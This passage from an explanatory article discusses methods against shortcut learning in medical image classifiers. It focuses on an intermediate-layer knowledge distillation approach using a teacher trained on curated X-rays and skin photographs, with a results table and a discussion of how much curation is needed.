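Spectral decoupling was better in both rows, but the additional images reduced both figures by almost the same amount. The researchers conclude that spectral decoupling did not prevent shortcut learning here and probably helped by making the networks less sensitive to differences between hospitals. It adds almost no computing time, so it may be worth using, but it is weakest when the shortcut is very easy.

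### A teacher trained on curated images

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, by Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, describes a method that also acts on the intermediate layers, but gives them an example of what to learn. The researchers added *diffuse* shortcuts to chest X-rays and skin photographs, in the form of noise spread faintly across the whole image. They also added *localised* shortcuts, which were small squares that either stayed in one place or moved from image to image.

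They attached a simple classifier, called a probe, to each of several layers and measured how far its output was from 0.5. A network trained with the noise became overconfident in its earliest layers, while one trained with the squares became overconfident mostly in later layers. An auxiliary network at one fixed position, like the sieve's, might therefore catch one type of shortcut and miss the other.

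Their remedy uses *knowledge distillation*, in which one network, the student, learns partly by imitating another, the teacher:

1. The developer selects a small set of training images with equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases and no shortcut.
2. The teacher trains on these images. The developer then freezes it and fits probes to its layers.
3. The student trains on the remaining images, which contain the shortcut. Its loss is the ordinary prediction loss plus the difference between its probes' outputs and the teacher's, and between the two networks' final outputs.
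4. After each pass through the data, the program refits the student's probes and continues.

If the student becomes very confident in an early layer because of the noise, its probe disagrees with the teacher's, which raises the loss.

The researchers also tried a version with no teacher, which pushed the intermediate outputs towards equal probabilities for both classes. This is the closest test of the sieve's idea on medical images here, although it works on many layers at once and throughout training. The table shows results for shortcuts that matched the label perfectly in training. "Gap" is the difference in sensitivity between aligned and misaligned cases, in percentage points. The AUROC comes from test images in which the shortcut was equally common in both classes.

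| Images and shortcut | Gap, ERM | Gap, no teacher | Gap, teacher | AUROC, ERM | AUROC, no teacher | AUROC, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 100 | 35 | 38 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| X-rays, fixed square | 100 | 11 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| X-rays, moving square | 99 | 14 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Skin, noise | 100 | 4 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Skin, fixed square | 78 | 7 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
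| Skin, moving square | 84 | 20 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Suppression alone removed most of the gap in every case, a better result than the clinical objection implies. But the teacher gave a higher AUROC every time, by 2 to 11 points. Discouraging early confidence seems to keep a network from using the shortcut without steering it toward the features it should use instead.

The student also did well on images from other sources. On X-rays from Boston, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.76, against 0.74 for a network trained on images without the shortcut. Imitating only the teacher's final output worked much less well, leaving gaps of 42 to 83 points on X-rays, so most of the benefit came from the intermediate layers. Applying the method to 5 of the 17 intermediate layers worked about as well as applying it to all of them.

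The comparison with other remedies is less convincing. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% of cases, Group DRO and Just Train Twice left gaps of at least 67 points on X-rays. But Boland and colleagues used the recommended settings without tuning, and both methods depend heavily on tuning. Neither method was given the curated images as a separate clean set. Last-layer retraining on the same curated images would have been a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't include it. The main comparisons also leave out the teacher, so it's unclear how much the student learned from the other images.

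### How much curation the teacher needs

The teacher in these experiments trained on 20% of the images. When it trained on only 5%, or 56 skin photographs, the student still relied on the shortcut much less than an ERM network did, though the student improved when the teacher had more images. A teacher can also train on another hospital's images, but it then needs considerably more of them.

For chest drains, a set of 56 would contain 28 untreated pneumothoraces and 28 X-rays with neither drain nor disease. In the invented collection, finding these would take about 170 readings, or half an hour at ten seconds each. The full 20%, or 2,000 images, would require 1,000 untreated pneumothoraces, but the collection has only 200.

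The curators also have to know what to exclude. To test the effect of mistakes, the researchers left the shortcut in some of the teacher's diseased images. With the moving square, the student did about as well as a network trained on clean data, even when 15% of the teacher's diseased images contained the square. With the noise or the fixed square, the student's results worsened at 5%. The researchers advise curators to focus on obvious features such as devices and hospital markings. This would help with drains, but a curator could easily overlook faint noise.

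Most experiments also used a validation set in which the shortcut didn't predict the label. The exception used simulated brain scans, where the shortcut was a subtle change in shape that matched the label in 65% of cases in the training, validation and test sets. The teacher also reduced the gap on these scans, but not to the level of a network trained without the shortcut. The researchers haven't yet tested the method on real shortcuts such as drains, or on transformers, where shortcuts may not appear at the same depths.

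A developer can train the student before release with little extra work, but applying the method to a model already in use requires retraining the whole network and retesting every finding.
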